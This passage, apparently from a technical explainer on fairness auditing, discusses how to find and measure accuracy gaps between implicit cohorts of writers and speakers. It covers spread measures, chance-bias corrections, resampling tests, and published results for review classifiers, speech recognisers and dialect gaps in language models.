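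The figures for single clusters are unreliable. LOGAN's worst race cluster contained only 29 comments that mention Black people. The classifier got 16 of them right, and six more correct answers would have nearly closed the gap. Zhao and Chang also measured the gaps on the same comments LOGAN had clustered, which tends to exaggerate the gaps.

The choice of vectors mattered even more. The main results used vectors from a version of BERT that had not been trained to detect toxicity. With vectors from the trained classifier, LOGAN's largest race gap was 34.1 points in the opposite direction, with higher accuracy for comments that mention Black people.

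LOGAN compares two known groups inside each cluster of texts, so it still needs group labels, which here describe the people mentioned in the texts and not the writers. The 2020 study clusters people into implicit cohorts and compares the cohorts with each other. If a classifier did equally badly on everyone in one cluster, LOGAN would find no gap there, but in the 2020 study that cluster would be the worst cohort.

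### Can people tell what a cluster has in common?

Patel and colleagues' method can find a badly served cohort without anyone knowing who is in it, but a developer who wants to collect more training data for that cohort needs a description of its members. Researchers have studied this problem as slice discovery, the search for groups of examples on which a model does unusually badly.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could describe such groups correctly. They trained a program to recognise objects in photographs and used two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of photographs on which it often failed. They showed 15 computer science students these groups and, for comparison, random selections of failures. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the program did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

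The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the program's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of that object in general. Across the three methods, 136 descriptions had enough matching photographs to test. Of these, 73% of the descriptions for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random failures. Only Domino's advantage over the random failures was statistically significant.

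Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for both algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms select the failures within a larger category. For example, a group might consist of snowy photographs in which the program missed a stop sign, although it recognises most stop signs in snow. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups that the algorithms found.

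Implicit cohorts should be less prone to the selection problem, because the clustering doesn't use errors. Their descriptions could still be wrong. A developer who reads some reviews from the worst cohort and decides that its members are Scottish can check this by measuring accuracy on new reviews by Scottish people.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that chooses which toxic-comment examples to show an annotator, who confirms whether each belongs to a given group. The experiments used existing labels instead of an annotator. A few hundred labels were enough to identify comments about women or Christians accurately. Groups based on readers' reactions, such as "sad" or "disagree", were harder to identify, and with one standard set-up, results barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Cohorts that share distinctive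 words should likewise be easier to recognise than cohorts that share a tone.

Other researchers start with descriptions instead of clusters. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that clusters of failures often lack coherence, and that newer methods first tag examples with attributes and then group them by tag. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model helps propose possible weaknesses of an image-recognition program, and statistical tests determine which are real. For text, a developer could list features such as Scottish vocabulary or missing punctuation and compare accuracy on texts with and without each. This produces groups with clear names, but it can miss features that nobody thought to list.

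A language model can also name the clusters. Miller and Alexander used Google's Gemini to name each cluster from its ten most frequent words and 20 sample biographies. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, warn that explanations from a separate model can be misleading because they aren't directly connected to how the classifier reached its answer. Their method uses classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" in a medical photograph, and then base their answer on those concepts. It groups errors by the concepts the classifier got wrong. The method recovered known biases better than earlier methods, but it works only for classifiers built this way, which usually need training data labelled with the concepts.

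### Do language clusters match social groups?

*Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) clustered equal numbers of male and female Twitter users by how often they used each of 10,000 words. The clustering did not use gender, yet 14 of the 17 clusters with at least 100 people were at least 60% male or 60% female, and one was 90% women. Two clusters contained features of African-American English, and one of these included "finna" for "fixing to". Several others reflected interests, including sport, politics and technology.

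The clusters also showed differences that a comparison of men and women would hide. Women overall used fewer dictionary words than men, 74.2 per 100 words against 74.9, but the rate was 75.6 in the cluster that was 90% women. This supports the 2020 study's argument that recorded attributes miss some of the variation in how people write.

When implicit cohorts only partly match social groups, the accuracy gap between cohorts is smaller than the gap between the groups, just as random mistakes in guessing gender shrink a measured gender gap. If accuracy depends only on gender, a ten-point gap between men and women becomes a two-point gap between a cohort that is 60% male and one that is 60% female. Similar accuracy in every implicit cohort is therefore weak evidence that a classifier treats social groups equally. Cohorts can also show a larger gap than the social groups do, if one cohort isolates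 the members of a group whose dialect is strongest and whom the classifier labels least accurately.

The most direct way to test whether cohorts match social groups is to count how many members of each group fall into each cohort. Patel and colleagues don't report these counts, although their Trustpilot data recorded gender and country, and they later combined implicit cohorts with gender to form smaller ones. For ethnicity, a developer could ask a sample of volunteers to report their own. To show that a match reflects dialect, the developer would also need to find it among people who write about the same topics, and to find known features of the dialect in their writing.

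If a cohort tracks ethnicity, membership of it may itself be sensitive data. The GDPR's stricter rules apply to personal data that reveal ethnic origin, even if nobody recorded the person's ethnicity directly. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing sensitive data because it could reveal their sexual orientation. A cohort label might count for the same reason, although it's unclear how reliable the inference would have to be. In the Dutch audit, about 19% of all the students had a non-European migration background, compared with 41% in the highest-risk cluster, so guessing that a member of that cluster had one would be wrong more often than right. If 90% of a cohort belonged to one ethnic minority, the label would be almost as revealing as a recorded ethnicity.

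This creates a conflict for developers, because the cohorts that best expose an ethnic gap are also the most sensitive. The Dutch audit reduced the problem by using aggregate data from the national statistics office, which supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. The office rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The researchers could then estimate the make-up of each cluster without learning any student's background. No such table exists for writing styles, but a company could send its cohort labels to a trusted organisation that holds ethnicity data and receive only the totals back.

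## Measuring the range of accuracy between cohorts

Once everyone has a cohort, a developer can compute the classifier's accuracy for each one and summarise the differences in a single number. Suppose four cohorts have accuracies of 70%, 68%, 66% and 60%, with a mean of 66%. The table shows four measures of the spread between them.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Best cohort's accuracy minus the worst cohort's | 10 points |
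| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 3.7 points |
| Maximum deviation | Largest distance from the mean | 6 points |
| Worst-cohort accuracy | Accuracy in the cohort the classifier serves least well | 60% |

The cohorts' accuracies are 4, 2, 0 and −6 points from the mean. The squares of these distances average 14, so the population standard deviation is √14, or 3.7 points. The sample standard deviation divides the sum of the squares by K − 1 instead of K, where K is the number of cohorts, which gives 4.3 points. With four cohorts, the sample standard deviation is always about 15% larger. Patel and colleagues don't say which they report.

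The mean gives every cohort the same weight, so it can differ from overall accuracy. If the fourth cohort had written half the reviews and the others a sixth each, overall accuracy would be 64%.

The first three measures don't depend on how accurate the classifier is overall. If accuracy fell by ten points in every cohort, only the worst-cohort accuracy would change.

### How the range and the standard deviation limit each other

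The 2020 study penalizes the range of loss across cohorts (the difference between the best and worst) but reports the standard deviation of accuracy. Even when both measures describe accuracy, one can fall while the other rises. For example, if retraining changes the accuracies of four cohorts from 71%, 71%, 61% and 61% to 72%, 66%, 66% and 60%, the standard deviation falls from 5.0 to 4.2 points, but the range grows from 10 to 12.

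They can't drift apart without limit, though. For K cohorts, the range is always at least 2 and at most √(2K) population standard deviations.

By Popoviciu's inequality, the range R is at least twice the standard deviation of the cohorts' accuracies. Every cohort's accuracy is within R/2 of the midpoint between the highest and lowest, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most R²/4. The average squared distance from the mean is never larger than that from any other point, so the standard deviation is at most R/2.

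Nagy published the upper limit in 1918, and *Remark On Variance Bounds* (Sharma, 2017) gives a short proof of it. The limit also follows from the distances of the best and worst cohorts from the mean. These distances add up to R, so their squares add up to at least R²/2. The sum of squares over all K cohorts is at least as large, and it equals K times the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so the variance is at least R²/(2K).

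With four cohorts, the range is between 2 and 2.83 standard deviations. Before retraining, it is 2 standard deviations because two cohorts share the highest accuracy and two share the lowest. After retraining, it is 2.83 because one cohort has the highest accuracy, one has the lowest, and the other two are exactly midway between them. With two cohorts, the range is always 2 standard deviations.

A reader who sees only standard deviations can be sure that the range has shrunk if the standard deviation falls by more than 29% with four cohorts, 50% with eight, or 68% with twenty. After a smaller fall, the range has probably shrunk, but it may have grown.

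Sharma also proves Samuelson's inequality, which limits each of K cohorts to within √(K − 1) standard deviations of the mean. If a study reports that four cohorts have a mean accuracy of 66% and a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the worst cohort can't be below 59.5%.

### How much range comes from chance

All these measures use observed accuracies, which vary by chance because each cohort has a limited number of test reviews. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy, the figure it would reach on an unlimited number of reviews, is 66% in every cohort. With n independent reviews, the standard error, which is the typical distance between observed and true accuracy, is

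√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true accuracy. For 1,000 reviews it is 1.5 points. One cohort might come out at 67.8% and another at 64.9%, so the observed range is positive although the true range is zero.

Factories face the same problem when they track the range of a few measurements to check that a machine is working properly, and statisticians have tabulated the answer for them. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives an expected range of 2.059 standard errors for four values and 1.128 for two. SAS's *D2 Function* gives the general formula for n values,

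∫ [1 − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ − Φ(x)ⁿ] dx,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The expression in brackets is the probability that x lies between the lowest and the highest of the n values. Adding it up over every x gives the average length of the interval between them.

The next table shows the expected range, in points, when every group has a true accuracy of 66%.

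| Test reviews per group | Standard error | Expected range, two groups | Expected range, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 reviews in each of four cohorts, chance alone produces a range of accuracy above 5.4 points about one time in twenty. It also produces a sample standard deviation of 1.4 points on average.

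A range across four clusters is therefore not directly comparable with a gap between men and women. Suppose a developer divides 4,000 test reviews equally among the groups being compared. The range expected from chance alone is 3.1 points for four clusters of 1,000, but only 1.2 points for two groups of 2,000. An observed range of 3 points between the clusters would be unremarkable, but a gender gap of 3 points would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

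The factors in the York table are for groups that all have the same standard error. But k-means often produces clusters of very different sizes, and a cluster with few reviews is especially likely to have the highest or lowest observed accuracy. Since the 2020 study doesn't give the sizes of its cohorts, readers can't calculate how much of each range to expect from chance.

### Correcting the bias

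Chance also exaggerates the range when the cohorts' true accuracies differ. The highest observed accuracy is at least the observed accuracy of the truly best cohort, so its average over many test sets is at least the true maximum. By the same reasoning, the lowest observed accuracy averages no more than the true minimum, so worst-cohort accuracy is too low on average. With four cohorts of 1,000 reviews each and a true accuracy of 66% in every cohort, it averages about 64.5%.

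In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of spread, including the range, the maximum deviation and the variance. Five of the six came from fairness research or software. All six overestimated the true spread on average, which the researchers proved for some of the measures and tested for all of them by simulation, dividing 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups. The bias grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. A company that compares a classifier's performance across 15 age groups and 40 languages might therefore conclude that language matters more, even if the true spread is identical.

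For the sample variance, Lum and colleagues give an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

A developer can estimate each squared standard error as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed accuracy, and subtract the average of these estimates from the observed variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for a different problem. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues replace it with zero.

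For accuracies of 70%, 68%, 66% and 60%, the sample variance is 18.7 (in squared percentage points). With 1,000 reviews per cohort, the average squared standard error is 2.2. Subtracting it leaves a corrected variance of 16.4, which lowers the standard deviation only from 4.3 to 4.1 points. With 100 reviews per cohort, the average squared standard error is 22.3, which exceeds the sample variance, so the corrected variance is set to zero. Chance alone would then produce a range of about ten points, the same as the observed range.

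Developers usually estimate the uncertainty of a corrected figure with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample from each group, as large as the group itself and allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the measure. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serve as an interval for the true value.

For measures of spread, the plain bootstrap fails badly. The original sample already differs from the truth by chance, and each new sample differs from the original by chance again. Lum and colleagues show that the variance of a group's accuracy in a bootstrap sample is

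2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²,

almost twice the original p(1 − p)/n. Their double-corrected estimator subtracts the average of this larger quantity from the variance in each bootstrap sample.

They tested it on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. In one case, every group had 50 people and a true accuracy of 80%, so the true standard deviation between groups was zero. Chance alone made the measured standard deviation about 5.7 percentage points in the original data and 8.0 in a bootstrap sample. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance over 1,000 simulations.

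| True accuracy | People per group | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 80% in every group | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult income dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and is a standard test for fairness methods. They trained a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and tested it on 30% of the records. The test set had five racial groups and eight age groups, some very small. People labeled in the dataset as American Indians and Eskimos made up 0.9% of the test set, and the oldest age group made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

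The intervals for the variance in true positive rate excluded zero for both race and age without the correction, which suggests a definite disparity, but included zero with the double correction. The true positive rate is especially vulnerable to small samples because it counts only people who actually earned more than $50,000, which makes the small groups even smaller. The corrected result is compatible with either equal treatment of the groups or a real disparity.

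Developers who want to claim parity need an upper limit on the gap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes how to bound each group's disparity using a held-out dataset, and how to flag groups whose disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance, such as 0.05. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers newer tests for both tasks.

### Several reviews by one person

The calculations so far treat every review as independent, but the classifier tends to get reviews by the same person right or wrong together. If it misclassifies one of Moira's sarcastic reviews, it will probably misclassify others. A tenth review by Moira therefore adds less information about the classifier's accuracy on the cohort than a first review by someone new.

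If everyone writes m reviews and r is the correlation between the results for two reviews by the same person, the squared standard error grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose the 1,000 reviews in each cohort come from 100 people who wrote ten each, and r is 0.1. The factor is then 1.9, so the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points, and the expected range across four equally served cohorts rises from 3.1 to 4.3 points.

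Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, studied this problem when testing whether one speech recogniser made fewer mistakes than another. They simulated results for 3,000 utterances in correlated blocks of 30. With a correlation of 0.1, a bootstrap that resampled single utterances gave 95% intervals that contained the true difference only 69% of the time. Resampling whole blocks raised this to 95%. The block intervals were 1.9 times as wide, close to what the formula above predicts.

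Liu and Peng also compared two real recognisers on recorded conversations and meetings. They resampled whole conversations in the first dataset and all of a speaker's utterances from a meeting in the second. The intervals were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide, respectively, as when they resampled single utterances. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) likewise recommends taking speakers into account.

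For implicit cohorts, this means resampling people and keeping each person's reviews together. The resampled accuracies give a standard error for each cohort's accuracy, and its square can replace p(1 − p)/n in the single correction. An interval for the range needs more care, because resampling people still adds noise to accuracies that already contain it.

### Random cohorts as a baseline

To check whether a range is larger than chance would produce, a developer can compare it with the ranges of random cohorts. The developer shuffles the cohort labels among the people, which keeps each cohort the same size, and calculates the range again. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a range at least as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a range about 1% of the time. If 400 do, the real cohorts are no better than random groups at revealing uneven accuracy.

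The random cohorts have the same unequal sizes as the real ones and keep each person's reviews together, so the baseline accounts for both. The method also works for the standard deviation or any other measure. Each grouping has its own baseline, so four clusters can be compared fairly with two genders. Zhao and Chang used a basic version of this method when they compared two random halves of their comments. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffle with a different measure of disparity.

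In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) warn that permutation tests are easy to misuse. Shuffling assumes that the groups are alike in every respect, while a developer usually wants to know only whether their accuracy is the same. If two groups have equal accuracy but one has more variable results, the test may report a gap too often. The remedy is to divide the difference between the groups by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after each shuffle.

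If every review were independent, cohorts with equal accuracy would also have equal variance, because the variance of a right-or-wrong result depends only on the probability of being right. But if one cohort has a few prolific writers and another has many occasional ones, their accuracies have different standard errors. It would then be safer to divide the difference in accuracy between each pair of cohorts by its standard error and use the largest ratio instead of the range.

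DiCiccio and colleagues also describe shuffling separately within each true category, so that a difference in the mix of categories doesn't count as unfairness. But most people give several different star ratings, so the developer can't shuffle within ratings while keeping each person's reviews together.

Shuffling doesn't correct for trying several values of k and reporting the largest range. To correct for this, the developer must either try the same values on every shuffle and keep the largest range each time, or choose k on some people and measure the range on others. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, divides speakers in the second way. It uses speakers with about half of the data to fit a detector, those with a quarter to choose settings, and those with the last quarter for the reported results.

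The text that determines someone's cohort should also be separate from the reviews used to measure accuracy. Suppose Glen's only test review is an odd one full of song lyrics. If that review is also used to compute Glen's vector, k-means may put Glen with other people who happened to write odd reviews, and that cluster's accuracy will be low because of those particular texts. A different set of reviews might show no gap. Patel and colleagues learned the vectors from people's "historical utterances", but they don't say whether these included any test reviews.

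### Very small cohorts

Some cohorts may be too small to show a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how extreme a small group's results must be before they count as evidence. The paper covers unfavourable decisions, but the arithmetic is much the same for wrong answers. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable decisions to show a significant disadvantage. If 90% are unfavourable, even a group that receives only unfavourable decisions needs at least 35 people to show one.

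Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, prove an upper limit on the error in a measured gap between groups' predictions. The limit grows roughly with √(log M / s), where M is the number of groups they check and s is the size of the smallest. Checking more groups raises the limit only slightly by itself, but cutting the smallest group to a quarter of its size doubles it. They therefore leave out groups that are too small, which leaves the classifier's treatment of those people unchecked.

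An alternative is to estimate accuracy for all the groups together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This might suit combinations such as women in the first implicit cohort, where results for other women and for men in the same cohort are informative. It helps less with a small cluster that shares no attributes with the others.

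### Every possible group

However many cohorts a developer chooses, a badly served group could still be spread across them. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, asked whether it is possible to check every group at once. Their measure is the largest value, over all possible groups g, of

w(g) · |L(g) − L|,

where L(g) is the average loss in the group, L is the average over everyone, and w(g) is a weight between 0 and 1. They assume that every loss is also between 0 and 1. If the weight is 1 for four chosen cohorts and 0 for all other groups, and a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the measure is the maximum deviation from overall accuracy.

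Khani and colleagues proved that nobody can reliably estimate the measure if every group has a weight of 1, whatever its size. If the true value for a population of reviews is below 0.5, replacing one review in a million can raise it to at least 0.5. Half of the replacements have a loss of 1 and half have a loss of 0, and each half is a group. The average loss over everyone must be at least 0.5 away from either 0 or 1, so the loss of at least one of these groups differs from the average by at least 0.5.

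A sample of 10,000 reviews has a 99% chance of containing none of the replacements. Samples from the two populations therefore almost always look the same, so any method that gives the right answer for the first population will usually give the wrong answer for the second. Collecting more reviews doesn't solve the problem, because the replacements could be even rarer.

Giving small groups less weight makes the measure possible to estimate. Khani and colleagues weight each group by sᵏ, where s is the group's share of the population and k is greater than 0 and at most 1. Testing every group separately is unnecessary because, when the reviews are sorted by loss, the group with the largest value always consists of all the reviews above some cut-off or all those below it.

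The number of reviews that guarantees an error of at most ε grows with 1/ε^(2 + 2/k). Halving the error takes 16 times as many reviews if k = 1 and 64 times as many if k = 1/2. A smaller k requires more data but gives small groups more weight. Even with a small k, the protection for small groups is weak. If the measure is 0.1 with k = 1/2, the average loss of a group with 25% of the population can differ from the overall average by at most 0.2. For a group with 1%, the limit is 1, which any group satisfies.

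A drawback of searching all groups is that, when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the group with the largest value is often just the set of all errors. For a classifier with 66% accuracy and k = 1/2, the measure is √0.34 × 0.66 = 0.385, whether the errors are spread evenly or all affect Scottish writers. To learn anything about people, a developer has to restrict the search to groups defined by who the writers are or how they write.

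Khani and colleagues offer a version that considers only groups defined by recorded attributes. For groups based on user vectors, a developer could apply Li and colleagues' method, which uses one part of the data to learn which features predict a high loss and another to estimate the loss in the worst group. Using the same data for both steps could select people whose reviews the classifier got wrong by chance.

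## The gaps found between cohorts of writers and speakers

Before adding any penalty, Patel and colleagues measured accuracy in each cohort on three datasets. Two contain business reviews, from Yelp and Trustpilot, and the task is to predict the star rating. The third contains requests to a voice assistant, and the task is to assign each to one of 23 domains, or subject areas.

The genders in the Yelp data are guessed from names, while the genders and countries in the Trustpilot data come from user profiles. Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard used review sites in *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* because social media usually lacks reliable information about the people who write. The voice-assistant data included gender and two confidence scores, one from the speech recogniser and one from the program that interprets the request.

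| Dataset | Cohorts | Accuracy (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Men, women | 63.06, 66.50 | 3.4 |
| Yelp | Four implicit cohorts | 67.40, 65.11, 64.45, 65.80 | 3.0 |
| Trustpilot | Men, women | 87.87, 91.09 | 3.2 |
| Trustpilot | UK, US | 86.12, 89.55 | 3.4 |
| Trustpilot | Four implicit cohorts | 88.50, 83.20, 89.01, 84.02 | 5.8 |

On Trustpilot, the classifier was less accurate for two of the implicit cohorts, which came from clustering reviewers by language, than for any explicit cohort. Its accuracy was 83.2% and 84.0% for these two, compared with 86.1% for British reviewers. On Yelp, accuracy was lower for men than for any of the four clusters, and the gender gap was larger than the range between clusters, even though chance alone produces a wider range among four groups than between two.

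The gender gap is just over three points on both sites, but mistakes are rarer on Trustpilot, so the relative gap is larger there. The classifier made 36% more mistakes for men than for women on Trustpilot, compared with 10% more on Yelp.

For the voice assistant, the researchers published only differences in accuracy. Accuracy differed by 3.8 points between men and women, by 4.9 points between requests with high and low speech-recognition confidence, and by 5.1 points between requests with high and low language-understanding confidence. Across the four implicit cohorts, the standard deviation was 2.05 points, which implies that the best and worst cohorts differed by between 3.6 and 5.8 points.

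The two confidence gaps are weak evidence that the classifier performs differently across groups of people. The researchers sorted individual requests by confidence, so one person's requests can fall in both cohorts. A television in the background can lower recognition confidence, as can an unfamiliar dialect, and a garbled transcript is hard to classify no matter who is speaking.

### What the missing cohort sizes leave undecided

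Without cohort sizes or error bars, readers cannot confirm that the gaps are more than chance. If the cohorts were equal in size, chance alone would produce average ranges as large as the reported gaps with about 1,100 reviews per cohort on Yelp (3.0 points) and about 150 on Trustpilot (5.8 points). Both sites have far more reviews than that, so the gaps may well be real.

If the Trustpilot gender and cluster comparisons used the same test reviews, overall accuracy must be at least 87.9%, the figure for men and the lower of the two gender figures. The plain average of the four clusters is 86.2%, so the clusters would have to differ in size. The two weak clusters could contain at most 23% of the reviews, even if all the other reviews were in the best cluster. The largest gap in the study would therefore depend on its smaller cohorts, whose accuracies are the most uncertain.

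### Other explanations for a gap

Even a gap too large to be due to chance might exist because the cohort on which the classifier does worse gives different star ratings, writes about harder topics, writes less, or has less reliable labels. The 2020 study doesn't test these explanations, but a developer with the data could.

As the equalized-odds example showed, a classifier can be more accurate for one cohort just because that cohort gives more of the ratings that are easy to predict. To remove this effect, the developer can measure accuracy separately for each rating, then average using the same weights for every cohort. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of five-star reviews and 70% of all others, whoever wrote them. Its accuracy is 90% in a cohort that gives five stars 80% of the time, and 85% in one that does so 60% of the time. If five-star reviews get a weight of 70% and all others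 30%, its weighted accuracy is 87.5% in both cohorts.

The same adjustment works for topic, with types of business in place of ratings. Comparing only reviews of the same business is stricter. But if one implicit cohort reviews only garages and another only restaurants, the data can't separate topic from style.

To test whether length explains the gap, the developer can compare reviews of similar length, or cut every review to its first 30 words and classify it again. If the gap closes, the longer reviews were probably easier to classify because they contained more evidence. The original gap still matters, because people who write tersely get worse results.

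Unreliable labels are harder to detect. On review sites the writer chooses the rating, and "Fine, would go again" might mean four stars to one writer and five to another. If a classifier correctly judges 90% of reviews in both cohorts, but 2% of the ratings are wrong in one and 8% in the other, its measured accuracy is about 88% in the first and 83% in the second. The developer can ask several people to guess the ratings from the text without telling them who wrote it. If these readers also do worse on the second cohort, its ratings may be inconsistent, or the readers may not know its dialect. Adding readers from that cohort would help show which.

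*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such checks can change the result. The study tested three speech recognisers on voice commands from 593 people. At first, the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken) was about twice as high for men as for women. People aged 31 to 45 also had a higher error rate than every other age group, which was suspicious because voices change little in middle age.

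The men in this dataset were far more likely than the women to be African American. When Herron and colleagues compared groups that differed in only one recorded attribute, the overall gaps for age and gender disappeared, but the gap between Black and white speakers remained. All three recognisers transcribed speech from Black native English speakers least accurately. Matching speakers in this way leaves fewer people in each group, and the researchers estimate that detecting a ten-point difference in word error rate takes about 35 speakers per group.

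They also point out that the right controls depend on the question. Researchers should compare people saying similar things if they want to know whether a recogniser performs worse on certain voices, but they should include differences in what people say if they want to know how well it serves people in practice.

### Finding badly served speakers at Amazon

In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of finding people whom Amazon's voice assistant served badly. The researchers lacked individual users' demographic details, so the first method used each device's approximate ZIP code and US census data. For each of several demographic categories, they looked for ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to it. They chose the category with the largest gap in the recogniser's confidence but didn't name it. Its 431 ZIP codes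 formed the "bottom cohort", and the other 41,000 or so formed the "top cohort".

The second method grouped speakers by the sound of their voices. A neural network turned each recording of the wake word, which activates the assistant, into a vector. The researchers combined each speaker's vectors and used k-means to sort the speakers into 50 clusters. They defined the bottom cohort as the five clusters with the lowest average recogniser confidence.

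| Measure | ZIP codes | Voice clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom cohort's share of the data | 0.8% | 10% |
| Extra word errors in the bottom cohort, relative to the top | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| All three human transcribers disagreed, top cohort | 16.9% | 11.8% |
| All three human transcribers disagreed, bottom cohort | 26.2% | 16.7% |

If the recogniser got 10% of words wrong in the top voice clusters, it would get 16.5% wrong in the bottom ones. This gap was larger than the one between ZIP codes and affected many more people, and finding it required no demographic labels. Choosing clusters by low confidence makes a large gap likely, but the researchers had chosen the ZIP codes in much the same way. The two methods used different datasets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers didn't know what the people in the bottom clusters had in common.

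The last two rows come from a check on the transcribers. Three of them listened to each recording independently, and they disagreed more often about the bottom cohorts. By the paper's definition, two randomly chosen transcribers disagreed 38% of the time for the top ZIP codes and 48% for the bottom ones. The rates were 28% for the top voice clusters and 37% for the bottom ones. The paper's printed rates are lower because its calculation counted one disagreeing pair instead of two when one transcriber disagreed with the other two.

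Dheram and colleagues found similar kinds of requests and levels of background noise in both ZIP-code cohorts, so these are unlikely to explain the gap. They suggest that transcribers may have had less exposure to the speech of underserved groups, just as the recogniser has. The human transcripts are the standard for counting the recogniser's errors, so if they contain more mistakes for the bottom cohort, some of the measured gap is label error.

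The researchers then tried to narrow the gap between the ZIP-code cohorts in a newer recogniser, where it was initially 56.3%. One method used transcripts from a stronger recogniser to raise the bottom cohort's share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%. Another gave the recogniser an extra input indicating the speaker's cohort.

| Training | Extra word errors in the bottom cohort | Change in bottom cohort's errors | Change in top cohort's errors |
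|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | | |
| More bottom-cohort data | 46.2% | −5.0% | +1.6% |
| Cohort as an input | 38.5% | −10.0% | +1.6% |
| Both | 40.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% |

Both methods narrowed the gap mostly by reducing the bottom cohort's errors. The top cohort's extra errors account for 23% of the narrowing with more data and 12% with the cohort input. Combining the methods didn't help further, perhaps because ZIP codes are a poor guide to speech. When the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the bottom cohort by sound, it confidently assigned only 40% of the added recordings to that cohort. They didn't test either method on the voice clusters.

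In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) sorted recordings into 50 voice clusters at Meta and trained a recogniser with the cluster number as an input. They replaced the number with "unknown" in a tenth of the training examples. The finished recogniser also receives "unknown", so nobody has to analyse a new user's voice.

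On a set of voice commands, errors fell for every group, but some gaps grew. The gender gap widened slightly because the word error rate fell less for men (from 8.45% to 8.21%) than for women (from 6.42% to 6.02%). On a set of recorded conversations, the gender gap narrowed from 6.6 to 4.8 points, almost entirely because results for men improved.

*Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that clustering also narrowed gaps in recognising emotion from speech. With 16 clusters, the method reduced the gap in true positive rates by 20%, but accuracy fell by 3.6%.

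### Dialect gaps in recent language models

Studies of language models can ask the same question in two dialects. The topic and the correct answer stay the same, so any gap must come from the wording. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming, each written in both standard American English and African American English. The table shows results for six of the eight models when they reasoned step by step.

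| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |

All eight models did worse overall in African American English than in standard English. GPT-5.5 gave 37 more wrong answers. There were exceptions on individual tasks, such as planning, where Qwen 8B solved 74.7% of the problems in African American English and 68.9% in standard English.

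A general sensitivity to unusual spelling or phrasing does not seem to explain the gap. Yang tested this on smaller open models by adding typing errors to the standard questions or translating them into other languages. These changes lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 points, compared with 3.09 for African American English, even though one version deleted 15% of the characters. The way models divide words into pieces does not fully explain the gap either. When Yang made the models read the text one character at a time, the gap widened in five of nine models and narrowed in four.

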